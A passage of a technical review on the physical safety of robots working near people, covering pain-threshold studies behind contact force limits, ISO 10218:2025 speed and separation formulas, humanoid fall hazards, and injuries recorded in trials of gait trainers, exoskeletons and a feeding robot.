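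One possible cause is the sensor film on the probe. It could not cover the corners, where pressure tends to peak, so the Mainz researchers estimated those values from neighbouring readings. The Magdeburg team filled the same gaps with a different calculation.

The Korean results also suggest lower values for the palm and thigh, although eleven people are too few to be conclusive. Park and colleagues found these lower values although they had participants stop the test at a higher level of pain, which they described as about half the peak pain of shutting a toe in a door. The German studies used the first slight pain as the threshold. If the Magdeburg value for the thigh is right, a robot's edge could press on the thigh about three times as hard as most people can bear without pain and still comply with the 2016 limit.

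For impacts, the specification doubled the pinching limits it had taken from the literature, on the reasoning that people tolerate a short blow better than a sustained squeeze. Behrens and Pliske found that they generally do, but the ratio of impact threshold to pinching threshold varied across the body. With the blunt probe, it was 2.8 at the end joint of the dominant index finger but only 1.2 at the breastbone, where doubling the pinching limit would set the impact limit too high. Han and colleagues found higher impact thresholds than the Magdeburg team, though still below the specification's limits. Their participants' limbs could move with the blow, and their probes spread the force over a larger area, so the difference doesn't mean that either set of values is wrong.

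Behrens and Pliske estimated the proposed impact limit for the neck without data from impact tests on the neck. They multiplied their results for the chewing muscle by 1.1, because the Mainz forces for the neck and chewing muscles had differed by about that factor.

### People the limits do not describe

All these studies recruited healthy people of working age, so they provide no limits for young children like those who played with the PeopleBots in Hertfordshire, or for people in their seventies and eighties. Muttray and colleagues warn that their results do not readily apply to people who are ill. Han and colleagues excluded anyone with diabetes, high blood pressure, a musculoskeletal disease or unusual sensitivity to pain, among many other conditions. They had not planned to exclude women, but too few applied, so they tested only men.

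Excluding ill people protects them during the experiment, and a committee would probably insist on it. But the resulting limits may be too high for a robot that will touch patients. A patient with fragile bones might suffer a fracture from a push that a healthy metalworker would barely notice.

The effect of age is uncertain even for healthy people. Cámara, Gharbo and Egloff, in *Age and Gender as Factors of Pressure Sensitivity of Pain-Free Persons*, note that earlier findings suggest that women and elderly people are more sensitive, but that the size of the differences varies between findings. Among the Korean men that Park and colleagues tested, those under 30 had lower thresholds than the older ones. None of the men was over 50, so the trend can't be extended to an 80-year-old with thin skin.

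People with reduced sensation pose a different problem, because all these experiments relied on the participant's pain to stop the test. In *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026) pressed probes of three sizes against the arms of 11 men, first on normal skin and then after applying a numbing cream. With the largest probe, the mean force at which the men reported pain just above the elbow rose from 32 to 77 newtons. The smallest probe also took more force to cause pain on numb skin, but the researchers found no clear difference with the middle one, the size used in Mainz, and cannot yet explain why.

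The experiment had no placebo cream, and the operator knew which skin was numb. The cream also works only to a depth of one or two millimetres, so it imitates nerve damage from diabetes or a spinal injury poorly. Still, the result shows how a stop button can fail to protect someone who feels less. The person presses it only after the machine has applied more force, and numbness does not make the tissue any stronger.

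### Pain as a stand-in for injury

Park and colleagues argue for basing the limit on pain. Nobody has accurate data on the forces that cause mild injuries, and experiments to collect them face ethical obstacles. Pain is also supposed to begin before injury, so a robot that stays below the pain threshold should not injure anyone. Researchers can find that threshold on a living person by stopping when pain begins.

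For most contacts with healthy adults, the evidence supports the assumption that pain begins at a lower force than serious injury. Thousands of presses and blows at the pain threshold left nothing worse than small bruises and marks on the skin. Lucas and colleagues cite earlier work by the Magdeburg group in which injury began at about three times the force that caused slight pain. They add that the link between pain and injury is not fully understood.

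The Mainz bruises show that the margin can disappear. Ten participants bruised even though they controlled the button and stopped at their own pain thresholds. A worker in a real collision cannot stop the robot this way, and the limit may lie well above that worker's own threshold. If people with low pain thresholds also bruise easily, a limit at the 75th percentile protects them less than the threefold margin implies, but none of these studies tested whether they do. The approach also cannot set a limit for the eye, because researchers could not responsibly measure a pain threshold there.

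Some researchers worry instead that pain is too strict a measure. Limits based on pain make robots slow, and the Magdeburg team has called for a debate about allowing contact up to the onset of injury, meaning a bruise or swelling. DGUV already describes both pain and the onset of injury as possible bases for a limit, depending on the collision risk in the workplace. To set injury limits for the whole body, researchers would have to bruise volunteers deliberately, as a few small studies have already done. An ethics committee would have to consider who benefits. Better data could reveal limits that are too high to keep workers safe, but companies that want faster robots would get much of the benefit from looser limits.

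## ISO 10218:2025 and the safety of collaborative robots

An engineer needs to calculate how fast the team's handover arm may move without exceeding a force limit in newtons. This calculation has been part of ISO 10218 since February 2025. Part 1 of the standard covers the robot as it leaves the factory. Part 2 covers what somebody then builds with the robot, and it contains most of the rules on contact with people.

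### From robots to applications

Before the revision, engineers had to combine the 2011 edition of the standard with ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification that lists the contact limits. ISO (2025) moved most of that specification into Part 2, on the grounds that collaboration "relates to the application and not to the robot alone". The requirements no longer use the term "collaborative robot", which manufacturers have used for years to sell light arms with rounded edges.

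ISO defines an application as the robot and its tool together with the workpieces, the task program and any supporting machinery. The handover arm with plastic cups and the same arm with screwdrivers are therefore different applications, and a manufacturer's assurance that the arm is safe is not enough for either. Somebody has to assess and test each combination. In a factory, this is usually the job of a specialist firm called the integrator. Nelson Shea, who led the ISO group that revised the standard and works for the manufacturer Universal Robots, warns in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) that many buyers put the equipment together themselves and may not realise that Part 2 applies to them. Its requirements cover the work of integration, whoever does it, so the integrator of a university's handover arm is probably the student who attached the gripper.

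Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218 clause by clause. They found that an integrator who relies on contact limits must now measure contact forces and pressures, which the 2011 edition did not require. This may be the revision's most useful change for an ethics committee, because a team that follows the standard will have a measurement report the committee can ask to see.

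Part 1 used to require only a few safety functions, which are control system functions that limit or stop the robot. It now requires more than 20, by Nelson Shea's count. Each has to reach a performance level, a grade from a to e for how rarely it may fail dangerously. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the default for a protective stop, which a sensor can trigger by itself, is level d, or less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The default for an emergency stop is level c. The stricter default for protective stops makes sense because an emergency stop works only if somebody sees the danger and presses the button in time. An ethics committee should therefore ask how the robot will stop if nobody presses the button.

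The revision also sorts robots into two classes. Class I is for manipulators that weigh no more than 10 kilograms, exert no more than 50 newtons and move no faster than 250 millimetres per second. Every other robot belongs to Class II. Hartmann and colleagues report that safety functions need only reach level b in Class I but must reach level d in Class II. Fifty newtons is below the lowest force limit in the 2016 specification, 65 newtons for the face, so lighter requirements seem reasonable for blunt contact. However, the class depends on the robot alone, so a weak, slow arm holding a scalpel can still be in Class I. If the handover arm's moving parts weigh 24 kilograms, it belongs to Class II.

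Nelson Shea expects ISO to withdraw the 2011 edition in spring 2027. Since September 2026, manufacturers have been able to use the new edition to show compliance with European machinery law.

### Power and force limiting

To find a safe speed, engineers model the collision as two masses and a spring. The robot is a mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part in its path is a mass m_H at rest, and the flesh between them is a spring of stiffness k. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) derive a speed limit from this model in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*.

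On contact the spring compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up. The force is greatest when the two move at the same speed, because after that the spring begins to relax. Momentum is conserved, so this common speed is m_R v / (m_R + m_H). Subtracting the kinetic energy at that moment from the robot's original kinetic energy gives the energy stored in the spring:

½ μ v², where 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R

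The quantity μ is the reduced mass, which is always smaller than either of the two masses. A spring compressed until it pushes back with force F holds an energy of F²/2k. If F is the highest force the standard allows on that part of the body, equating the two energies gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F / √(μk)

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reprints the 2016 specification's values for the human body. For the chest, these are a force limit of 140 newtons under sustained pressure, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and a mass of 40 kilograms. The force limit doubles to 280 newtons for a brief impact. The specification calculates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the mass of its load, so an arm with 24 kilograms of moving parts and no load counts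 as 12 kilograms.

The reduced mass is then about 9.2 kilograms. With the stiffness converted to 25,000 newtons per metre, √(μk) is about 480, and dividing 280 by 480 gives a speed of 0.58 metres per second, less than half of walking pace. A collision at that speed puts about 1.6 joules into the chest, roughly the energy of a one-kilogram bag of sugar dropped from 16 centimetres.

The revision kept these inputs. Hartmann and colleagues found that ISO had kept the body values when it moved them to Annex M of Part 2, and Zanella and colleagues describe the methods for the two kinds of contact as unchanged. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that the final draft also contains the rule about half the robot's mass. Annex M is guidance, though the binding text refers to it.

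Some engineers have objected that the specification treats every collision as perfectly inelastic, as if the body absorbed all the lost energy, when people and robots bounce apart to some degree. Zanella and colleagues reply that the derivation of the limit holds however much energy the rebound returns, because the force peaks before any rebound begins.

The force and the masses are the weaker inputs. The force reaches its limit at 0.58 metres per second, but the pressure may reach its limit at a lower speed if the contact area is small. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) calculated a speed of 0.42 metres per second for nearly the same chest collision, with an arm of 23.9 kilograms, but it used the pressure limit and assumed a contact area of one square centimetre.

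The force limit itself may be too high. Multiplying the Magdeburg team's limit for the breastbone by its impact ratio gives about 96 newtons instead of 280. With that lower force, the formula gives a speed of 0.2 metres per second, about a third of the permitted speed. A committee could reasonably ask researchers to use the lower figure, since a handover study loses little if the arm moves slowly.

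Hitting a volunteer in the face is unacceptable at any speed this formula gives. *Safe physical HRI* notes that the 2016 specification allows no head contact at any energy above zero, and Hartmann and colleagues found that the 2025 text requires a specific risk assessment for contact with the face or head. The handover volunteers sit facing the arm, so the team has to keep it away from their heads another way, such as by limiting how high it can reach.

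### Clamped and free contact

The chest calculation assumes that the person can move with the blow. If the person's back is against a wall, the chest behaves as though its mass were infinite. The reduced mass then equals the robot's mass, and the formula becomes v = F / √(k m_R). The force limit also falls from 280 to 140 newtons, because the doubled limit applies only to a brief impact. ISO calls clamping *quasi-static contact* and a blow from which the body can recoil *transient contact*.

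Clamping matters far more for a hand than for a chest, because a free hand is so light that it moves out of the way. The table shows the highest speeds for the 12-kilogram robot, using the 2016 force and stiffness values. The clamping speeds are calculated for an immovable body part, as Zanella and colleagues recommend.

| Contact | Force limit | Mass of body part | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
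| Chest, free | 280 N | 40 kg | 0.58 m/s |
| Chest, clamped | 140 N | immovable | 0.26 m/s |
| Hand, free | 280 N | 0.6 kg | 1.35 m/s |
| Hand, clamped | 140 N | immovable | 0.15 m/s |

An arm that is allowed to strike a volunteer's hand in mid-air at 1.35 metres per second must therefore slow to about a ninth of that speed if it could press the hand against the table. The handover arm works above a table, so the slower speed is the design limit whenever the gripper moves down towards it.

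A hard, brief blow to a body part that cannot recoil falls between ISO's two categories. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper that shares the specification's name, identifies four ways of reading the 2016 text for such a case. Two engineers could therefore both say they had followed the specification and still set different speed limits for contact with the chest. One who allows 280 newtons and treats the body as movable arrives at 0.58 metres per second, while one who allows 140 newtons and treats it as immovable arrives at 0.26.

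*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* describes a reduced-speed mode in the final draft of the new standard, under which any contact counts as safe while the robot moves at less than 0.25 metres per second. That cannot be right for every arm, because the formula predicts that a 12-kilogram robot moving at 0.25 metres per second would press a clamped hand with about 237 newtons, well over the limit of 140 newtons.

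The formula also leaves out the force the motors can keep applying after the arm has trapped a hand. It accounts only for the arm's energy on contact. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives the limit for the back of the hand as 280 newtons in the first half-second and 140 newtons after that, so the robot has half a second to detect the contact and reduce its force to the lower limit.

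### Speed and separation monitoring

The alternative is to stop the robot before it can touch anyone. Sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the control system brakes the robot when that distance falls below a minimum. To find the minimum, an engineer adds up everything that brings the robot and the person closer together after a sensor detects the person and before the robot stops.

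Suppose a person walks towards the handover arm at 1.6 metres per second, the usual assumption in machine safety, while the arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The control system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then brakes at a constant rate and stops in 0.3 seconds.

- The person keeps walking for the full 0.4 seconds and covers 0.64 metres.
- The arm covers 0.10 metres before it starts to brake.
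- It covers another 0.15 metres while braking, because its average speed during that time is half a metre per second.
- Margins add 0.20 metres, for errors in locating the person and the robot and for how far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.

The total is 1.09 metres. In symbols, with v_H for the person's speed, v_R for the robot's, t_r for the reaction time, t_b for the braking time and C for the margins:

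S = v_H (t_r + t_b) + v_R t_r + ½ v_R t_b + C

More than half of the distance comes from the person's walking, so even a slow robot needs a good deal of space. If the arm moves faster, at 2 metres per second, and its brakes are no stronger, it takes 0.6 seconds to stop and the minimum distance grows to 2.12 metres. Unlike the contact limits, the distance formulas in Annex L are now a binding part of the standard.

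This method protects both the volunteer and a visitor walking past the table. It requires only sensors that detect people and does not depend on how much pain they can tolerate. A handover study has to combine it with contact limits, since the arm must come within reach. The arm moves quickly when everyone is far away, slows to a speed at which contact is permissible as someone approaches, and stops only if necessary. In *Safe physical HRI*, the robot had to begin slowing from full speed when a person was 0.73 metres away. From the reduced speed of 0.42 metres per second, stopping completely before contact would have required 0.60 metres.

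### What a learned controller can change

Some inputs to the two formulas, such as the stiffness of a person's chest and their walking speed, don't depend on software. But retraining a controller can change the robot's speed and posture, the object in the gripper and the task, and each of these changes the result.

Speed is the simplest case, because an independent safety layer can measure it and stop the arm when it goes too fast.

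Posture is harder to account for, because ISO's rule of half the moving mass gives the same figure however the arm is bent. The mass a person feels depends on the arm's position and the direction of the blow. A straight arm pushing along its own length feels much heavier than the same arm swinging sideways. For a blow in direction u, the effective mass is 1 / (uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u), where the matrix M describes how the arm's mass resists movement at each joint and J relates the speeds of the joints to the speed of the gripper. Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO's figure is often too cautious, which only slows the work, but is too low in some postures. If the handover arm's effective mass were really 20 kilograms, a blow to the chest at 0.58 metres per second would reach about 340 newtons instead of 280.

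Engineers who write a fixed program can check the few postures it uses. But a learned controller may reach for the same cup in a new way after an update, and a team that measured contact forces beforehand would have measured them in the wrong postures. An update could also invalidate a calculation of the robot's safe speed, if that speed depends on the controller. This is true of a design by Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, whose controller makes the arm behave as if it were lighter. They showed in simulations of two robots that the arm could then move faster within the 2016 limits.

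The team has tested the robot only with empty cups. If it picks up a 5-kilogram toolbox, its effective mass under ISO's rule rises from 12 to 17 kilograms, and the permitted speed for contact with a chest that is free to move falls from 0.58 to 0.51 metres per second. At the old speed, the arm would hit with a force of about 318 newtons, 14% over the limit. That excess is unlikely to turn a harmless bump into a serious injury, but the team's calculation no longer holds, and the arm also takes longer to stop. With a sensor in its wrist, the robot could weigh the object and lower its speed limit to match.

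This kind of correction does not work for a knife. If a volunteer asks a foundation-model robot for something to open a box, the robot may pick up a craft knife from the table and hold it out blade first. The knife hardly changes the arm's mass, so the force calculation still gives a speed of about 0.58 metres per second. But if one centimetre of a blade a tenth of a millimetre wide touches the back of a hand, the contact area is a hundredth of a square centimetre. The pressure limit of 190 newtons per square centimetre then allows a push of only 1.9 newtons, about the weight of a small apple.

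Even that figure would not make the knife safe. The pressure limits come from tests with a blunt probe, which cannot show whether a blade at the same pressure breaks the skin. Blades also cut by sliding, which neither formula takes into account. The team has to treat cutting as a separate hazard and remove the knife, cover the blade or keep the arm away from people while it holds one. Under ISO's definition, the robot with the knife is a different application from the robot with the cup, and somebody should have assessed it before the volunteer sat down. Yet a single spoken request created this new application without anyone updating the controller or changing the code.

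A new task can affect the speed limit as much as a new object. If the same robot begins wiping the table between handovers, it may press a resting hand against the surface, and the speed limit for contact with a hand drops from 1.35 to 0.15 metres per second. A team that cannot predict what its robot will do has to calculate the limit for the heaviest object the gripper can lift, the worst posture and a clamped hand, and must keep sharp objects out of reach. The robot would then need at least four seconds to move a cup 60 centimetres, which is acceptable for many studies.

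Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition now requires a checksum for safety settings, a short code calculated from the stored values that changes if anyone alters them. An inspector could compare the checksum at the start and end of a study to catch unnoticed changes. But the requirement applies to the settings of safety functions, such as the maximum speed. A team could retrain the learned controller every night without changing the checksum, so a matching checksum shows only that the safety settings have stayed the same.

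### Laboratories, hospitals and homes

ISO 10218 applies in an "industrial environment", which ISO defines as a workplace where the public has restricted access or would not reasonably be expected to be present. A note to the definition names laboratories, and another note excludes laboratory automation from medical use. The standard therefore covers a robot that moves samples in a laboratory where trained staff work.

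The introduction to Part 2 of ISO 10218:2025 describes the people allowed near the robot as "working adults", and the scope excludes hazards that arise "when the public or non-working adults have access". The most natural reading is that the standard covers a graduate student who works in the laboratory, but not a volunteer from the public or a visitor in the corridor. A company that tests a robot on its own employees therefore stays within the scope more easily than a university that recruits through a notice board.

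A university team should still use the formulas because no other published method is as well developed. But it should not tell an ethics committee that compliance with ISO 10218 shows that the volunteers are safe.

ISO 10218:2025 does not cover medical or healthcare uses, prosthetics and other aids for physically impaired people, machines that lift or carry people, or consumer products such as household robots. It therefore excludes a feeding arm for someone who cannot lift a spoon and a robot that helps a stroke patient to walk, even if their arms or motors are industrial parts.

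ISO 13482, first published in 2014, is the relevant standard for robots in homes and public places. ISO has prepared a second edition that covers service robots in personal and commercial use and sets requirements for physical contact with people. It is not meant for industrial or medical robots. In June 2026 the second edition was a final draft awaiting formal approval, and the 2014 edition remains the reference until the new one replaces it. For a handover study that aims at a future household robot, ISO 13482 may well suit the volunteers better than ISO 10218.

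ISO is also drafting ISO 25874, a standard that sets requirements common to industrial and service robots. According to the working draft's summary, service robots may meet people of any age or ability. That describes research volunteers much better than "working adults" does, but the standard is at an early stage and the draft excludes medical devices.

### Robots that fall when they lose power

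When someone presses the emergency stop on an ordinary robot arm, the motors lose power, brakes lock the joints and the arm stays where it is. A two-legged robot cannot stop this way, because it stays upright only while its motors make small corrections many times a second. If the motors stop, it falls over. Locking the joints does not help, because a rigid figure on two small feet also topples.

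If a humanoid robot is modelled as a uniform rod 1.7 metres tall that weighs 60 kilograms and tips over from its base, its top hits the floor at √(3gL), or about 7 metres per second, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the rod's length. The fall releases about 500 joules, some 300 times the energy that the contact limit allows for the chest. A real robot's knees may buckle and soften the fall, and only part of the energy would go into a person underneath. Still, pressing the button could make a robot that was only behaving oddly fall on a volunteer beside it.

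The alternative is a controlled stop, in which the robot crouches or sits down before it switches off. If crouching takes two seconds, a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second covers more than three metres before the robot is still. The minimum distance must also allow for the robot falling at full length if the manoeuvre fails. A controlled stop also requires power, working sensors and a working balance controller. If that controller is learned and is the part that has failed, the stop depends on the software it should protect people from. In a laboratory, researchers can hang the robot from an overhead frame so that it doesn't fall when they cut the power. This works for a test on the spot, but not for a robot that has to walk across a room and hand somebody a cup.

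No published ISO standard deals specifically with this problem. Part 2 of ISO 10218 now allows for an arm on a mobile base but does not cover the hazards of the base's movement, and a separate ISO draft for other industrial mobile robots excludes balancing robots. ISO is writing ISO 25785-1 for machines that, in its words, "could become unstable in the absence of power", whether they have legs or balance on wheels. The work began in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group. By June 2026, ISO had sent a committee draft to its members for comment, with several stages left before publication. Part 2 of ISO 25785, on how to put such robots to use safely, is planned for later. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, also found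 that safety standards lag behind the technology.

The draft will not cover most volunteers either. Like ISO 10218, it applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict their access, so it does not cover a humanoid in a family's kitchen. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are controlled solely by a person. It would therefore not apply to a humanoid that a researcher steers by remote control throughout an experiment, even though that robot would fall just as hard if someone cut the power.

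## Injuries in trials of walking robots, and trials of feeding robots

Force limits and stopping distances give only a prediction of how much harm a robot can do, and checking it requires counting the people who get hurt. Medical researchers have done this for machines that move patients' legs, because they have to record harm to participants in clinical trials.

### Gait trainers

A gait trainer moves a patient's legs through the motions of walking, doing heavy work that otherwise needs two or three therapists. In an exoskeleton trainer such as the Lokomat, the patient hangs in a harness over a treadmill while motorised braces strapped to the legs bend the joints. Other trainers hold only the feet and move them as they would move in walking.

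Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues (2020), in *Occurrence and Type of Adverse Events*, searched the literature up to mid-2019 and found 50 studies, with 985 participants, that made a specific statement about adverse events. Somebody was harmed in 18 of the studies, and the other 32 stated that nobody was. The studies reported at least 169 events among 79 to 124 people, or 8–13% of participants. The range is wide because some papers gave no exact counts, only phrases such as "a few patients" or "some minor bruising".

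At least 96 events, more than half, affected skin and soft tissue, mostly where a cuff or harness rubbed or pressed. Another 40 affected muscles, joints or bones, and 21 were physiological, mainly changes in blood pressure. Bessler and colleagues graded an event as mild if the patient could easily tolerate it, moderate if it interfered with treatment but simple measures dealt with it, and severe if it incapacitated the patient and needed medical attention. Only three events were severe: an open skin wound, a damaged tendon and a broken shinbone. The papers gave too little detail to grade 43 events.

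| Gait trainer | People | Events | Events per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lokomat | 489 | at least 81 | 16.6 |
| HAL | 108 | 18 | 16.7 |
| Gait Trainer | 301 | 9 | 3.0 |
| LokoHelp | 22 | 57 | 259 |

These figures probably exaggerate the difference in danger between the LokoHelp and the Gait Trainer, which they put at more than eightyfold. Most of the LokoHelp events were complaints about an uncomfortable harness, and one of its two studies also listed headaches and menstrual cramps. Its events had the lowest average severity of the four machines. The nine Gait Trainer events were eight episodes of low blood pressure and a painful knee, and none was mild. Among the 301 people who used that machine, some probably had chafing that went unrecorded. A single Lokomat study that gave questionnaires to its young patients supplied 47 of the 169 events in the whole review.

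Bessler and colleagues left out papers that did not mention adverse events, so their overall rate of 8–13% covers only studies that looked for harm, some more carefully than others. Nobody knows whether the excluded trials were safer or just did not report harm. A few of the included papers were case reports written because a patient had been hurt, which pushes the rate up.

A newer review of 38 studies, *Clinical Application of Wearable Devices in Stroke Rehabilitation*, found much the same. Most adverse events were mild, such as pressure marks, tired muscles and passing discomfort, and the studies still differed considerably in how they monitored and reported harm. Events were more common when patients first wore a device and after training became more intense. Patients need the closest watching at those times, which is harder with an exoskeleton that tunes itself and may raise the intensity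 without a therapist deciding to.

The 14 healthy people in Bessler and colleagues' review had no adverse events, but each of their studies lasted a single day. A team that tests its robot on students for an afternoon will learn little about sores that develop over weeks in patients with poor circulation. The contact limits for collaborative robots don't help much either, because they are based on brief presses and blows. According to Bessler and colleagues, nobody has yet defined how much pressure and sideways rubbing a patient's skin can safely take from a robot strapped to it.

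### Broken bones

The patient with the broken shinbone had an incomplete spinal cord injury, which leaves some function below the injury. The patient had completed 18 half-hour sessions in the Lokomat, five a week, and complained of pain at the front of the knee at the start of the nineteenth. The researchers reported no unusual incident that could explain the fracture. A scan afterwards showed low bone density, though not low enough to have excluded the patient from the training.

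Free-standing exoskeletons, which a person wears to walk across a room, have also broken bones. In *Locomotor training using an overground robotic exoskeleton in long-term manual wheelchair users*, one participant fractured both heel bones after two familiarisation sessions and the first training session. An experienced physiotherapist had screened the participant and checked that they could tolerate standing for 30 minutes, as the manufacturer recommended. The paper cites a similar fracture of an ankle bone in another trial, and a review that put the overall fracture rate at 3.4% of participants. That rate is far higher than the one fracture among 985 people in gait trainers, though the two reviews covered different machines and patients.

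Misaligned joints are one cause. A mechanical knee is a hinge with a fixed axis, while the axis of a human knee lies inside the leg and shifts a little as the leg bends. Suppose the two axes are a distance *d* apart and both knees bend by an angle θ while the thigh stays still. The brace then tries to carry its shin cuff away from the shin by

2*d* sin(θ/2)

If the hinge is two centimetres too low and the bend is 60 degrees, the cuff would have to move two centimetres. It is strapped to the leg and cannot move that far, so the motors drag on the skin and load the bone. *Overground robotic training effects on walking and secondary health conditions*, a systematic review of exoskeleton studies, cites misalignment as one of the main causes of leg fractures, especially in weakened bone. The researchers suspected a simpler cause for the heel fractures, the force of each heel strike. That force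 was about 36% of body weight, which a healthy heel bears easily.

Bones weaken when they don't bear weight. *Knowledge Gaps in Biophysical Changes After Powered Robotic Exoskeleton Walking* cites a bone density loss of 3–4% a month within the first year after a spinal cord injury. If that rate held for the whole year, the person would lose about a third of their bone density. The wheelchair-user study notes that some exoskeleton trials mostly recruited people in that first year, when they may still have been losing bone. These trials' results may therefore look better than someone who has used a wheelchair for twenty years can expect.

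A person with full sensation would feel the cuff pulling and ask to stop, but many people with spinal cord injuries would feel little or nothing. The exoskeleton fractures occurred mainly in people with complete injuries. The numbing-cream experiment in Magdeburg suggested that a stop button offers such patients little protection if they rely on pain to know when to press it. Staff have to look for damage themselves, as one Lokomat team did by examining patients before and after every session.

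According to the systematic review, it is currently difficult to set a bone-density threshold for excluding people with weak bones, and standing in an exoskeleton might also strengthen bone. In one small study, bone density in the shin rose by 14.5% in five people after six weeks of training, though the change was not statistically significant. A strict threshold would also exclude many of the people the exoskeleton is meant for. At a minimum, it seems a committee should ask for a bone scan before training and a consent form that mentions fractures.

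### Reporting rules for device trials

In the United States, a trial of a walking robot that is not yet on the market normally comes under the FDA's rules for investigational devices. The requirements depend on whether the device poses a significant risk, which for a machine of this kind means the potential for serious harm to a participant's health, safety or welfare. The sponsor, usually the company or university running the trial, judges this first. The ethics committee can disagree, and the FDA makes the final decision. A significant-risk trial needs approval from both the FDA and the committee, while a non-significant-risk trial needs only the committee's approval and carries lighter duties. Trials that use a marketed device for its cleared purpose are generally exempt from these rules. Given the fractures, a committee would have good reason to treat a new exoskeleton for people with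 spinal cord injuries as a significant risk.

An "unanticipated adverse device effect" is serious harm associated with the device, of a nature, severity or frequency that the research plan did not describe. Investigators must report such an effect to the sponsor and the committee within ten working days. The sponsor must evaluate it and report the result to the FDA, the committees and the other investigators within ten working days of hearing about it. A team that lists fractures as a known risk warns its participants more fairly, but a fracture then requires these reports only if it is more severe than the plan described or if such fractures become more frequent than the plan described.

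ISO 14155, the international standard for clinical trials of medical devices, requires investigators to document every adverse event and judge how serious it was and whether the device caused it. The standard leaves reporting deadlines largely to national regulators. It defines a serious event by its grave consequences, such as death, lasting impairment or a hospital stay, and uses "severe" to describe intensity. A severe headache, for example, may not be serious. The definition of an adverse event also covers device users and other people when the device is involved, so investigators would record an injury to a therapist whose hand got caught in a brace. Under the Common Rule, they would have to report that injury only if it was an unanticipated problem.

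*Safety & efficacy of a robotic hip exoskeleton on outpatient stroke rehabilitation* reports that 41 participants completed 738 sessions and had 34 adverse events. The researchers judged that six of these happened during training and were possibly related to the device: a bruise, a fall, knee pain, high blood pressure and two cases of muscle cramp or fatigue. The participants recovered fully from all six. Only the high blood pressure was unanticipated, and under the FDA's definition an unanticipated event needs a fast report only if it is also serious.

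The paper reports six device-related events, a rate of 0.81% of sessions. That is about 15 events per 100 participants, close to the roughly 17 per 100 that *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* takes from the gait-trainer review. A volunteer deciding whether to join for 18 sessions needs the rate per participant. The paper also reports the events not attributed to the exoskeleton, so readers can see how many were ruled out.

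### Feeding robots outside the laboratory

A feeding robot brings a fork to the face of somebody who may be unable to lift a hand or turn away. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly tested such robots in laboratories. Some tested them in stages. In the work reported in *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), researchers fed nine able-bodied people, the paper's first author and one disabled man at home before inviting eight people with motor impairments to their laboratory. This order is sensible for finding software faults, but an able-bodied person can lean back from a badly aimed spoon, so the early stages could not fully test the main danger.

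*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, describes two studies held outside the laboratory with the approval of the University of Washington's review board. Both took place in 2024, according to the university's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025). In the first, six people with motor impairments each used the robot to eat a meal in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. In the second, one of the six, Jonathan Ko, used it to eat ten meals at home over five days. Ko, who is paralysed from a spinal cord injury, is also a co-author of the paper.

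The robot was a light arm holding a fork with a force sensor. Its controllers aborted a movement if the measured force passed 1 newton on the way to the face, around 50 newtons while spearing food, or 4 newtons otherwise. The face limit in the 2016 contact specification is 65 newtons, so the team left a wide margin. The fork stopped short of the mouth, and the person leaned forward to take the bite.

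A separate program, the watchdog, checked that the force sensor and the emergency stop were connected and that nobody had pressed the stop. If the arm received no "all clear" for half a second, it stopped. After a software change, the fork moved at 12 centimetres per second near the mouth, so it could travel 6 centimetres in that time. Each participant had an emergency button within reach and could pause the robot through a web app on a phone or tablet. During the campus meals, one researcher ate with the participant, another took notes and a third monitored the software, ready to shut it down.

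The researchers published a detailed log of what went wrong. Many entries are trivial, such as strawberries sliding off the fork, but some matter for safety:

- The first participant pressed "back" to send the arm away from his mouth. It withdrew, detected his face and came straight back, because he had left an automatic setting switched on.
- During the third participant's meal, the arm made an extremely large, unexpected movement on its way to the plate. A researcher pressed the emergency stop and nothing happened. A second researcher had to shut down the software.
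- The arm made a similar movement during the next meal, which was Ko's. He pressed the emergency stop himself, and the arm stopped immediately.

The team did not replace the button's worn adapter, or change the software to reject such large movements, until after Ko's meal. Ko therefore ate with a robot that still had the fault that had made somebody press the stop button, and with a button that had just failed. It worked for him partly by luck. The button was plugged into the laptop's audio socket and depended on the watchdog program to stop the arm, whereas the red button on the Hertfordshire robots was hardwired to the motors' power. An ethics committee should ask for a hardwired button, and for a rule that no one else eats with the robot until a failed stop button has been repaired and tested.

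At home, reflections from Ko's forehead confused the face detector until a caregiver put a cap on his head. In some lighting he didn't trust the robot to approach him by itself, so he steered it to his mouth with the app. The fork came towards him at eye level whatever he adjusted, and he did not want it near his eyes. The pain experiments set no limit for the eye, and a 1-newton force cut-off acts only after the fork has touched something.

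Ko's caregivers cooked, refilled the plate and picked up what the robot dropped. One did the laundry while he ate, which was one of his goals for the week. An occupational therapist judged that the robot had raised his independence at meals from "dependent" to "supervision", with a caregiver on standby. Nanavati and colleagues want researchers to be absent from future long-term trials because their presence affects how people use the robot. That makes scientific sense, but a researcher shut down the software when the button failed in this trial, and future trials would lack that safeguard.

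### A fork inside the mouth

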